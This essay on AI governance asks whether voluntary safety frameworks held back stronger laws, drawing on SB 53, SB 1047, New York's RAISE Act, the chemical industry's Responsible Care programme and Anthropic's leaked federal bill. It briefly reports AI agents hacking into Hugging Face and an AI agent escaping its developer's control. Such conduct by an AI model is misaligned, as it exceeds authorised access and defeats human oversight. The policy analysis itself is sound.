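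SB 53 also lets a company change its framework. If Anthropic's pause commitment had been in such a framework, the company could still have removed it by publishing the new text and a justification within 30 days. It would not have had to list every change, which is an important gap because companies leave many changes unannounced.

*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve others, defends this design as deliberate. It argues that governments may be stuck with bad rules if they fix the details too early, but may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 therefore trusts companies to design their own safeguards, makes them disclose the evidence, and lets the state check it. What the state learns can inform stricter laws later. The writers know the subject well, though one has since joined Anthropic and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.

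This is a good argument for letting companies write the first draft, but California has mostly trusted the companies rather than checked their claims. It receives summaries that the companies write, and SB 53 gives it no power to test a model itself. According to an earlier California Assembly analysis, one version of the bill would have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own protocols, starting in 2030 to give auditors time to build expertise. Under the final law, developers only have to describe how they use third parties and to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

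Europe's law is harder to dismiss as a set of self-written promises, because officials can inspect a model and restrict its sale whatever the developer's framework contains. But its strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained about this in an open letter in November, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check companies' figures on computing power and test results. The criticism that the laws amount to self-written promises is mostly right about California and New York, but whether it is right about Europe will depend on how often officials use their powers.

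None of these laws fills the gap that Campos put first in 2023, the lack of a stated acceptable probability of catastrophe. SB 53 defines how much harm counts as a catastrophe but sets no limit on its probability, so a developer can comply without stating one.

### Has the first law led to stronger ones?

Hubinger's argument depends on what happens after the first law, and the evidence so far is mixed. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, describes how SB 53 has spread, with New York following it and Illinois enacting a law of its own. The 72-hour deadline and the power to write rules, both added by New York, improve on SB 53.

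But New York had started with a tougher bill. Its maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one, until amendments cut both by 90%, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. California had made the same cut, from $10 million to $1 million, before it passed SB 53. On penalties, California's earlier law helped to weaken New York's, which is the opposite of what Hubinger predicted.

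Events may yet lead to laws that legislative momentum has not produced. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI asked the state in August 2026 to strengthen the law, which it had opposed, after its agents hacked Hugging Face. Hubinger had expected opportunities like this. In November, Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers were still urging California to make sure that the government hears about serious incidents.

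Campos's worry about time looks stronger than it did in 2023. Twenty-seven months passed between Anthropic's first policy and SB 53 taking effect. Six months later, an AI agent made one of the first serious escapes, and the law did not cover it. From January 2027, a state department must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers, and the legislature would still have to act on them. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, said at the time that regulators should be able to update the rules themselves and that companies should have to give more detail about their tests. New York can do some of this, starting in 2027. Hubinger now thinks the kind of regulation his plan relied on is very unlikely.

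### Would these laws have come anyway?

The EU would almost certainly have regulated AI without any company's policy, since the Commission had proposed the AI Act two years before the first policy appeared. The policies could only influence the details, mainly through the Code of Practice.

The evidence from California is more mixed. The demand for SB 53 came from advocacy groups rather than the companies. A California Legislature analysis lists its sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Anthropic supported the bill but did not sponsor it. Legislators had already passed SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024 and which its author, Scott Wiener, still thinks was better than SB 53. Legislators evidently wanted to regulate AI, but the companies' voluntary policies already existed by then, so SB 1047 does not show what legislators would have done without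 those policies.

The policies had more influence on what SB 53 contains. Legislators based the bill partly on the 2025 *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by a group of experts working for the governor, which set out the "trust but verify" approach. When the group published its draft, Anthropic commented that many of the recommendations already reflected what leading companies did, and gave its own RSP as an example. Anthropic had an interest in claiming credit, but the legislature's finding about industry practice supports its claim. The remark also shows that many of the recommendations would require little change from a company like Anthropic.

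But the experts went beyond copying the companies and recommended outside assessment. The Assembly turned this into compulsory audits, though the requirement was later dropped from the bill. Legislators in both states also drafted penalties ten times larger than the ones they passed. The companies' policies therefore did not keep legislators from considering stricter rules. The final laws mostly required what the leading companies were already doing, with reports and modest fines added.

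Without the policies, California would probably still have passed some law on frontier AI, perhaps later. With no existing framework to require, legislators would have had to write the safety rules themselves or make developers liable for the harm their models caused, as SB 1047 would have done.

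## Have voluntary policies held back stronger rules?

Legislators in California and New York drafted stricter rules than they passed. Displacement, in which voluntary measures weaken binding rules or reduce demand for them, could explain this. Ordinary lobbying could also explain it, since lobbying weakens bills even in industries where no company has published a safety policy. Asking how a company's policy could have affected the outcome helps to tell the two apart.

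| How a policy could displace a law | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower demand: voters, campaigners or officials believe the companies have the problem in hand | People who learn about the policies become less keen on regulation | Demand for regulation keeps growing after companies publish policies |
| Copying: legislators write the companies' policies into law and go no further | Duties survive in a bill only if companies already perform them | Laws contain duties that companies had not volunteered for |
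| Lobbying: companies cite voluntary measures as a reason to reject or override a law | Letters or proposals offer a voluntary measure in place of a legal duty | Companies cite their policies as a reason to pass a law |

Federal pre-emption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, would count as displacement only if someone offered voluntary policies as the justification or the replacement. Congress might override state laws just because companies dislike having to follow fifty sets of rules.

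Other industries have regulated themselves for much longer than AI companies have, and economists and political scientists have studied the results.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The American chemical industry had a bad reputation in the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989, the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a health, safety and environmental programme that every member had to adopt.

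Responsible Care had much in common with today's safety frameworks. It listed over a hundred management practices but did not say how far a company had to cut its pollution. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

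In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether the members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then measured how far each facility's emissions were above or below the level they estimated was normal for its size and type.

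Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and in two of the statistical models they improved more slowly. The slower improvement was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. But this check could only use companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them, as membership grew from 130 to 160. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme did little to improve its members than that it made them worse.

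The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, still fell by nearly half. After 1990, non-members cut their emissions faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were.

King and Lenox studied pollution rather than politics, so their findings don't show whether Responsible Care displaced a law. They do show that a voluntary programme can reassure people without changing much, which is when displacing a law does the most harm. This result applies only partly to AI. The safety frameworks have the same weak points, since companies set their own thresholds and mostly judge their own results. But only about a dozen companies have published one, so each company is easier to watch,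 and Anthropic's biology safeguards show that a policy can change what a company does.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's self-regulation, which another scholar had judged highly successful. The nuclear programme had fewer participating companies and was backed by a regulator. The nuclear operators' institute twice passed its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". AI companies have begun to give such outsiders access, but those in America cannot impose penalties.

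Andrew King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often on third-party checks. He cites a federal report that credits his research with helping Responsible Care to improve. If the report is right, outside criticism can strengthen a weak voluntary scheme. However, Responsible Care's critics had emissions data that companies were legally required to report, and AI developers publish nothing as easy to compare.

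### Can heading off a law be good for the public?

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, 2000) models how an industry might restrain itself to avoid a law. In the model, campaigning for a law is expensive, so if companies do enough voluntarily, the law would add too little to be worth the campaign.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law would be worth 100 to the public and that campaigners would have to spend 30 in money and effort to win it, for a net gain of 70. If the industry volunteers measures worth 75, the law would add only 25. That is less than the 30 needed to win it, so the campaigners don't campaign. The companies have displaced the law, but the public gains 75 instead of 70.

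Maxwell and his colleagues set out conditions under which everyone gains from self-regulation in this way. They found some support for their model in data on toxic chemicals, which showed that companies reduced their releases when the threat of regulation grew. They measured that threat by the membership of conservation groups.

The public can still lose if it overestimates the companies' voluntary measures. Suppose a law would be worth 70 to the public, and the voluntary measures seem to be worth 75 but are really worth 20. Campaigners still don't push for the law, and the public is 50 worse off than it would have been with it. Safety-washing can therefore turn a harmless displacement of the law into a harmful one. The public also loses if the companies later withdraw the measures, as Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment. Campaigners can start again, but they will have lost time.

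In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad model how companies, activists and regulators respond to one another over time. They find that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs "but also leads to delays". A few years' delay may be tolerable when the harm is gradual and reversible, but it is much worse if Campos is right about how soon the risks from AI will rise.

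The models can help work out when displacement would be harmful, but they can't show that it happened in AI. They also assume that people have a fair idea of what a law would be worth. Estimates of the risk from AI differ so widely that two legislators could disagree about whether the same safety framework covered most of the danger or almost none.

### Do voluntary measures reduce support for regulation?

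The most direct evidence comes from *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018). It reports experiments on how three groups that press for environmental rules (voters, activists and government officials) respond when companies take voluntary steps to protect the environment.

Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek tougher regulation. The effect on activists is the most surprising, because they have the strongest reasons to distrust a company's promises. The effect on officials matters most to whether voluntary programmes displace regulation, because officials can act on their views directly. Malhotra and colleagues ran an experiment, so they could show that the programmes caused the change in attitudes, but nobody has shown this for AI policies.

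The effects were strongest when every company in an industry joined. AI companies' policies are therefore less likely to displace a law, because several companies that signed the Seoul commitments have never published a framework, and campaigners can point to them. However, an agreement that covered all the leading developers might be more reassuring than a dozen separate policies.

There are other reasons to be cautious about applying the result to AI. People have decades of experience with pollution and with companies' promises to reduce it, but very little with AI catastrophes. Someone who had never worried about AI might first hear of the danger from a company's safety policy and become more supportive of regulation. Two experiments published in 2019 found a similar effect outside AI. When companies announced changes to their practices, public support for a law requiring those changes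 could rise, depending on people's politics.

Three years of safety frameworks do not seem to have satisfied American voters. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes the view that voters in the November midterms sent a message that they were "unhappy about AI". They might have been unhappier without the policies, but demand for regulation has not disappeared. If the policies did hold back regulation, they probably did so more through legislators and lobbyists than through public opinion.

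### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was the first big test of how companies with safety policies would respond to a strict bill. It would have required the developers of the most expensive models to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have made companies liable for some harms.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. OpenAI argued in an August 2024 letter that the federal government, not the states, should regulate the most serious risks, and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Meta was among those worried about the bill's effect on developers who release their models' weights. These arguments concern innovation and jurisdiction, and companies in any industry might have made similar ones.

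Anthropic's role is harder to classify. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. It wanted the bill to drop a proposed state agency and to penalize companies mainly after a catastrophe, instead of enforcing safety standards before any harm. It argued that the science was too young for the state to prescribe what companies should do. Legislators accepted many of the changes. Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the new version's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain and did not fully endorse the bill.

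In that second letter, Anthropic used the voluntary policies as an argument for the bill. It pointed out that several leading developers already had safety protocols like those the bill would require, while others had none or had been vague about theirs, and that nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests. Defenders of RSPs had hoped companies would use the policies this way. But Anthropic had also helped remove some of the bill's pre-harm enforcement and had argued for letting each company decide the details of its own protocol.

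Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. He also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe and that companies had to adopt safety protocols. He did not say that voluntary policies were enough.

Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 may not be his real ones, and the industry had lobbied him hard. Still, critics who think RSPs displaced regulation have to explain why the legislature passed the bill anyway, and why Newsom did not mention RSPs as an alternative when doing so would have helped him defend the veto.

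### The fight over state laws in 2025

In 2025, OpenAI came closer to proposing that voluntary commitments replace state rules. In March it proposed to the White House that companies get relief from state AI laws in return for entering a voluntary partnership with the federal government. In August, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, it wrote to Governor Newsom suggesting that the state treat developers as complying with its rules if they had signed Europe's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

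In both cases OpenAI offered a voluntary commitment in place of a duty that a state would impose. The idea has some merit, because if a company has already given a federal agency its models to test, doing similar paperwork for California may add little safety. But a company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement, unlike a law.

Neither proposal got OpenAI what it wanted at the time. California passed SB 53 without a general exemption for companies with such agreements. The US House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

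Dario Amodei had argued against the moratorium in the *New York Times* that June. He called a ten-year ban too blunt and asked Congress to require the largest developers to publish their safety policies and test results. He noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published such policies, but that their incentives to keep doing so might change as models became more powerful. Anthropic changed its own pause commitment eight months later, which supports his argument for a law, though the law he described would not have prevented that change.

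In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration's main complaint was that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies down. This attempt at federal pre-emption did not depend on any company having a safety framework, and opponents of state regulation had plenty of arguments besides companies' voluntary policies.

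### The White House accord

In September 2026, the administration introduced its alternative to regulation, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI in general). Leading companies signed this set of voluntary commitments with the president. According to Amodei, it called for industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators.

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that, under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are settled.

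This may matter less than it seems, since auditors need time to prepare. But King and Lenox's findings raise the question of what happens when an auditor finds a failure. If the only consequence is embarrassment, the accord has the same weakness as Responsible Care. If the White House is willing to use its other powers against a company that fails, the accord could work more like the nuclear industry's programme, but only for as long as the administration cares about the accord.

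The White House and some leading companies have also signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is unclear whether this is part of the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) described the commitment as a voluntary path towards a self-regulation standard and "in many ways a positive step", though he thought it left some questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

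The case for self-regulation is stronger in AI than in most industries. Companies understand their models better than officials do, and the models change several times a year. Legislation written for 2023's models could by now require useless tests. A voluntary standard also costs the government little, a factor included in Egorov and Harstad's model. These are good reasons to let companies work out the technical details, but weaker reasons to leave compliance voluntary, because a regulator could enforce a standard that the companies had written and revise it as often as they do.

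Malhotra and colleagues' results suggest that a measure like the accord would reduce demand for a law. The accord is modest, it covers most of the leading American developers, and officials have publicly approved it. It came two months after Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan AI safety bill.

The timing proves little, however. Stanton reports that Republicans in Congress had done little to regulate AI, following Trump, who had dismissed calls for regulation. If the realistic alternative to the accord was no federal rules, the accord did not displace any. That defence will be weaker from January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress.

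### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, summarises the draft and safety advocates' objections to it. Anthony Cimino, head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, then defended the draft in a post. Mowshowitz (2026) answered him point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

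| Subject | What the draft would have done | Main objection | Anthropic's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Overridden state rules on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting | The federal standard was too weak to justify this | It would rewrite the wording, which was "not precise enough" |
| Blocking a model | Let only the Commerce Department seek a block, by persuading a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent | The government should be able to act first and argue in court later | Courts should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that nobody could use the power |
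| Size of the harm | Required a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The threshold was too high | It came from California law and probably needed another look |
| Evaluators | Made them register with the Commerce Department and report imminent risks within 72 hours | They needed no licence and could certify themselves | States should keep an important role in setting standards for them |

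The draft would have left some state laws in place, including those on child safety, civil rights and whistleblowers, and injured people could still have sued under state common law. But disclosure and incident reporting are central to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic was proposing to override much of SB 53, which it had supported a year earlier.

The draft was stronger than those state laws in some respects, since California and New York cannot keep a dangerous model off the market and do not require outside evaluators to check models. According to the journalist Shakeel Hashim, it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act because it set no standards for evaluators and made it much harder to block a model. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, predicted that evaluators without licences would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The draft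 allowed developers to pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. That rule would not solve the problem Bullock described, because a developer could hire a more lenient evaluator next time.

The power to block a model was also narrow. It covered only imminent and very large dangers from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If officials learned that a new model could probably break into hospital networks, but had no evidence that anyone was about to use it that way, they might well fail to prove an imminent risk. By the time they could, the model would be in use around the world.

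Cimino compared the power to courts' existing ability to act quickly on workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replied that it makes sense to weigh harms against benefits for ordinary dangers like those, but some mistakes with AI can't be undone. He also argued that the government had in practice already blocked a model, Anthropic's Fable 5, before arguing its case. The government followed no formal procedure, and he thought the episode had permanently damaged relations with America's allies. A clear legal power that companies could quickly challenge would be better for everyone. Anthropic's fear of abuse is reasonable, but a fast appeal would address it without requiring the government to win its case before acting.

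#### How the California threshold moved

The harm threshold in the federal draft is the best evidence of copying in the AI record. Cimino said that Anthropic took it directly from California law. California uses the threshold to help define which risks a company's framework must cover and which incidents the company must report, while the federal draft would have used it to determine when the government could stop a model.

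A threshold that suits one of these purposes may not suit the other. California's threshold had already proved too high for reporting when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the state decided that the incident did not count. Mowshowitz points out that the threshold was always a compromise between people who wanted it lower and companies that wanted it higher. Once California had settled on it, Anthropic could present it as an existing standard.

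#### Was this displacement?

Cimino said that some members of Congress would not pass an AI safety law unless it also limited other regulation, so a useful bill had to offer them something. He said that Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. The draft was a poor offer by that test, but it did offer federal pre-emption in exchange for a law, rather than a voluntary policy in place of one. Anthropic did not argue that its RSP made state laws unnecessary.

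Cimino also said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wants in law. Mowshowitz was unconvinced because people in Washington treat a draft bill as a statement of what its author wants. If a company known for supporting regulation opens with a weak draft, legislators may take it as the most they can reasonably ask for. Amodei later told Nathan Calvin that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and the company promised to revise the wording on state laws. It promised only further discussion of most of the other objections.

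### Amodei's calls for a slower pace

At about the same time, Amodei was publicly asking for stronger rules. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and the industry together govern the pace of AI, and that America coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Cimino said some of these ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could be put into a bill.

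The second essay, in November, outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. This is much more than the leaked October draft contained. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, sums up the new direction as "a federal floor, not a ceiling". A floor would let states pass stricter laws, which the October draft would have prevented in several areas.

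Anthropic asked for a legal power to block its own releases only a few weeks after listing its shares, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it uses voluntary policies to keep regulation away. According to Stanton, Amodei also warned in the November essay that people should not trust big technology companies to regulate themselves.

#### Who should design the rules?

Dave Karpf raises a different objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei is probably sincere but argues that nobody should let the AI industry shape its own regulation. He thinks Amodei consistently calls for rules that would give Anthropic an advantage over its rivals, such as a requirement that everyone adopt the tests and audits Anthropic already has. He wants existing regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, to be much more aggressive.

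Karpf's best point is about the pay of embedded evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and an evaluator who does similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job there. If the evaluators are paid as well as the staff, the money will probably come from people who have invested heavily in the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, and notes that the evaluators, unlike bank examiners, are not backed by the threat of government fines.

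King and Lenox's results support Karpf on the need for penalties. But he was writing in September about a voluntary scheme, and by November Amodei wanted to make embedded evaluators compulsory. A compulsory scheme would still have the problem of pay unless a public body employed the evaluators or limited how soon they could move to a company they had examined.

Whether Amodei's proposals favour Anthropic depends on the details. A compulsory audit would cost Anthropic less than it would cost a rival that had never had one. A limit on how fast AI can improve itself would restrict whichever company was furthest ahead, and Anthropic has already said that its own threshold for AI-driven research has been met. But making every developer wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next one might also help the leader stay ahead. A rule can be good even if it serves a company's interests, so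 Karpf's argument is a better reason to have someone else write the details than to reject the proposals.

### Was there any political will to displace?

Holden Karnofsky argues that voluntary policies had little regulation to displace. He had hoped that if governments became serious about AI risk, they would treat the companies' voluntary practices as a minimum and build on them. If governments did not, those practices might be the best anyone could get, and he believes this is what happened. He has seen almost no appetite for limiting the size of training runs or otherwise slowing AI down immediately, regardless of what companies published.

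Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals in Amodei's second essay had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". If the head of one of the most valuable AI companies cannot interest Congress in regulating his own industry, Anthropic's RSP is unlikely to have been the main obstacle to regulation.

Karnofsky's argument that political will was lacking applies better to Congress than to the states. California's legislature passed SB 1047, and New York's first passed a tougher version of the RAISE Act than the final one, so both were willing to go further. Companies also help create or weaken political will, as critics of Anthropic's leaders have pointed out, so its absence can't fully excuse them. Habryka would add that the AI safety field might have created more political will by putting less into conditional promises.

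### What can be said about cause

Nobody can know what would have happened since 2023 without the policies, but some explanations of the record predict different laws. If legislators mainly copied the companies, their laws should contain the same measures as the policies. If they mainly gave way to companies that did not want to pay for strict rules, their laws should contain the cheap measures and leave out the expensive ones, whether or not a policy included them.

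Most provisions can't separate the two explanations. Publishing a safety framework was both common and cheap, and it became law. Compulsory outside audits were both rare and fairly expensive, and California dropped them. Two other provisions are more useful:

- Protection for whistleblowers is cheap, and not every company had volunteered for it. California made it law anyway.
- Stating when a company would stop developing a model could be very expensive to honour, but by 2025 most of the published frameworks did so. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require it.

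In both cases, cost predicts the outcome better than copying from RSPs does. Two cases are a small sample, and legislators may have had other reasons, but the pattern suggests that the laws are weak mainly because strict rules are expensive and companies resisted them, as they would have without RSPs. Copying probably influenced the form of the rules more than their strictness, especially the decision to let each company write its own thresholds.

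The evidence on lobbying is mixed. OpenAI twice offered voluntary agreements as a way around state law, but didn't get the exemption it wanted. Anthropic cited responsible scaling policies in support of SB 1047 and SB 53, then proposed overriding parts of state law for reasons unrelated to those policies. Malhotra and colleagues have shown that voluntary measures can reduce demand for regulation, but nobody has tested whether AI policies have this effect, and voters remain unhappy.

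The new Congress will provide the best test so far of whether voluntary policies hold back stronger rules. Legislators will have the FRONTIER Act, Amodei's proposals and a voluntary accord under which auditors are already working. If companies or the White House tell them that the accord makes a law unnecessary, and enough of them agree, that will be the clearest case yet of a voluntary policy displacing regulation. They could instead make the audits compulsory and give a regulator the power to act on the findings.
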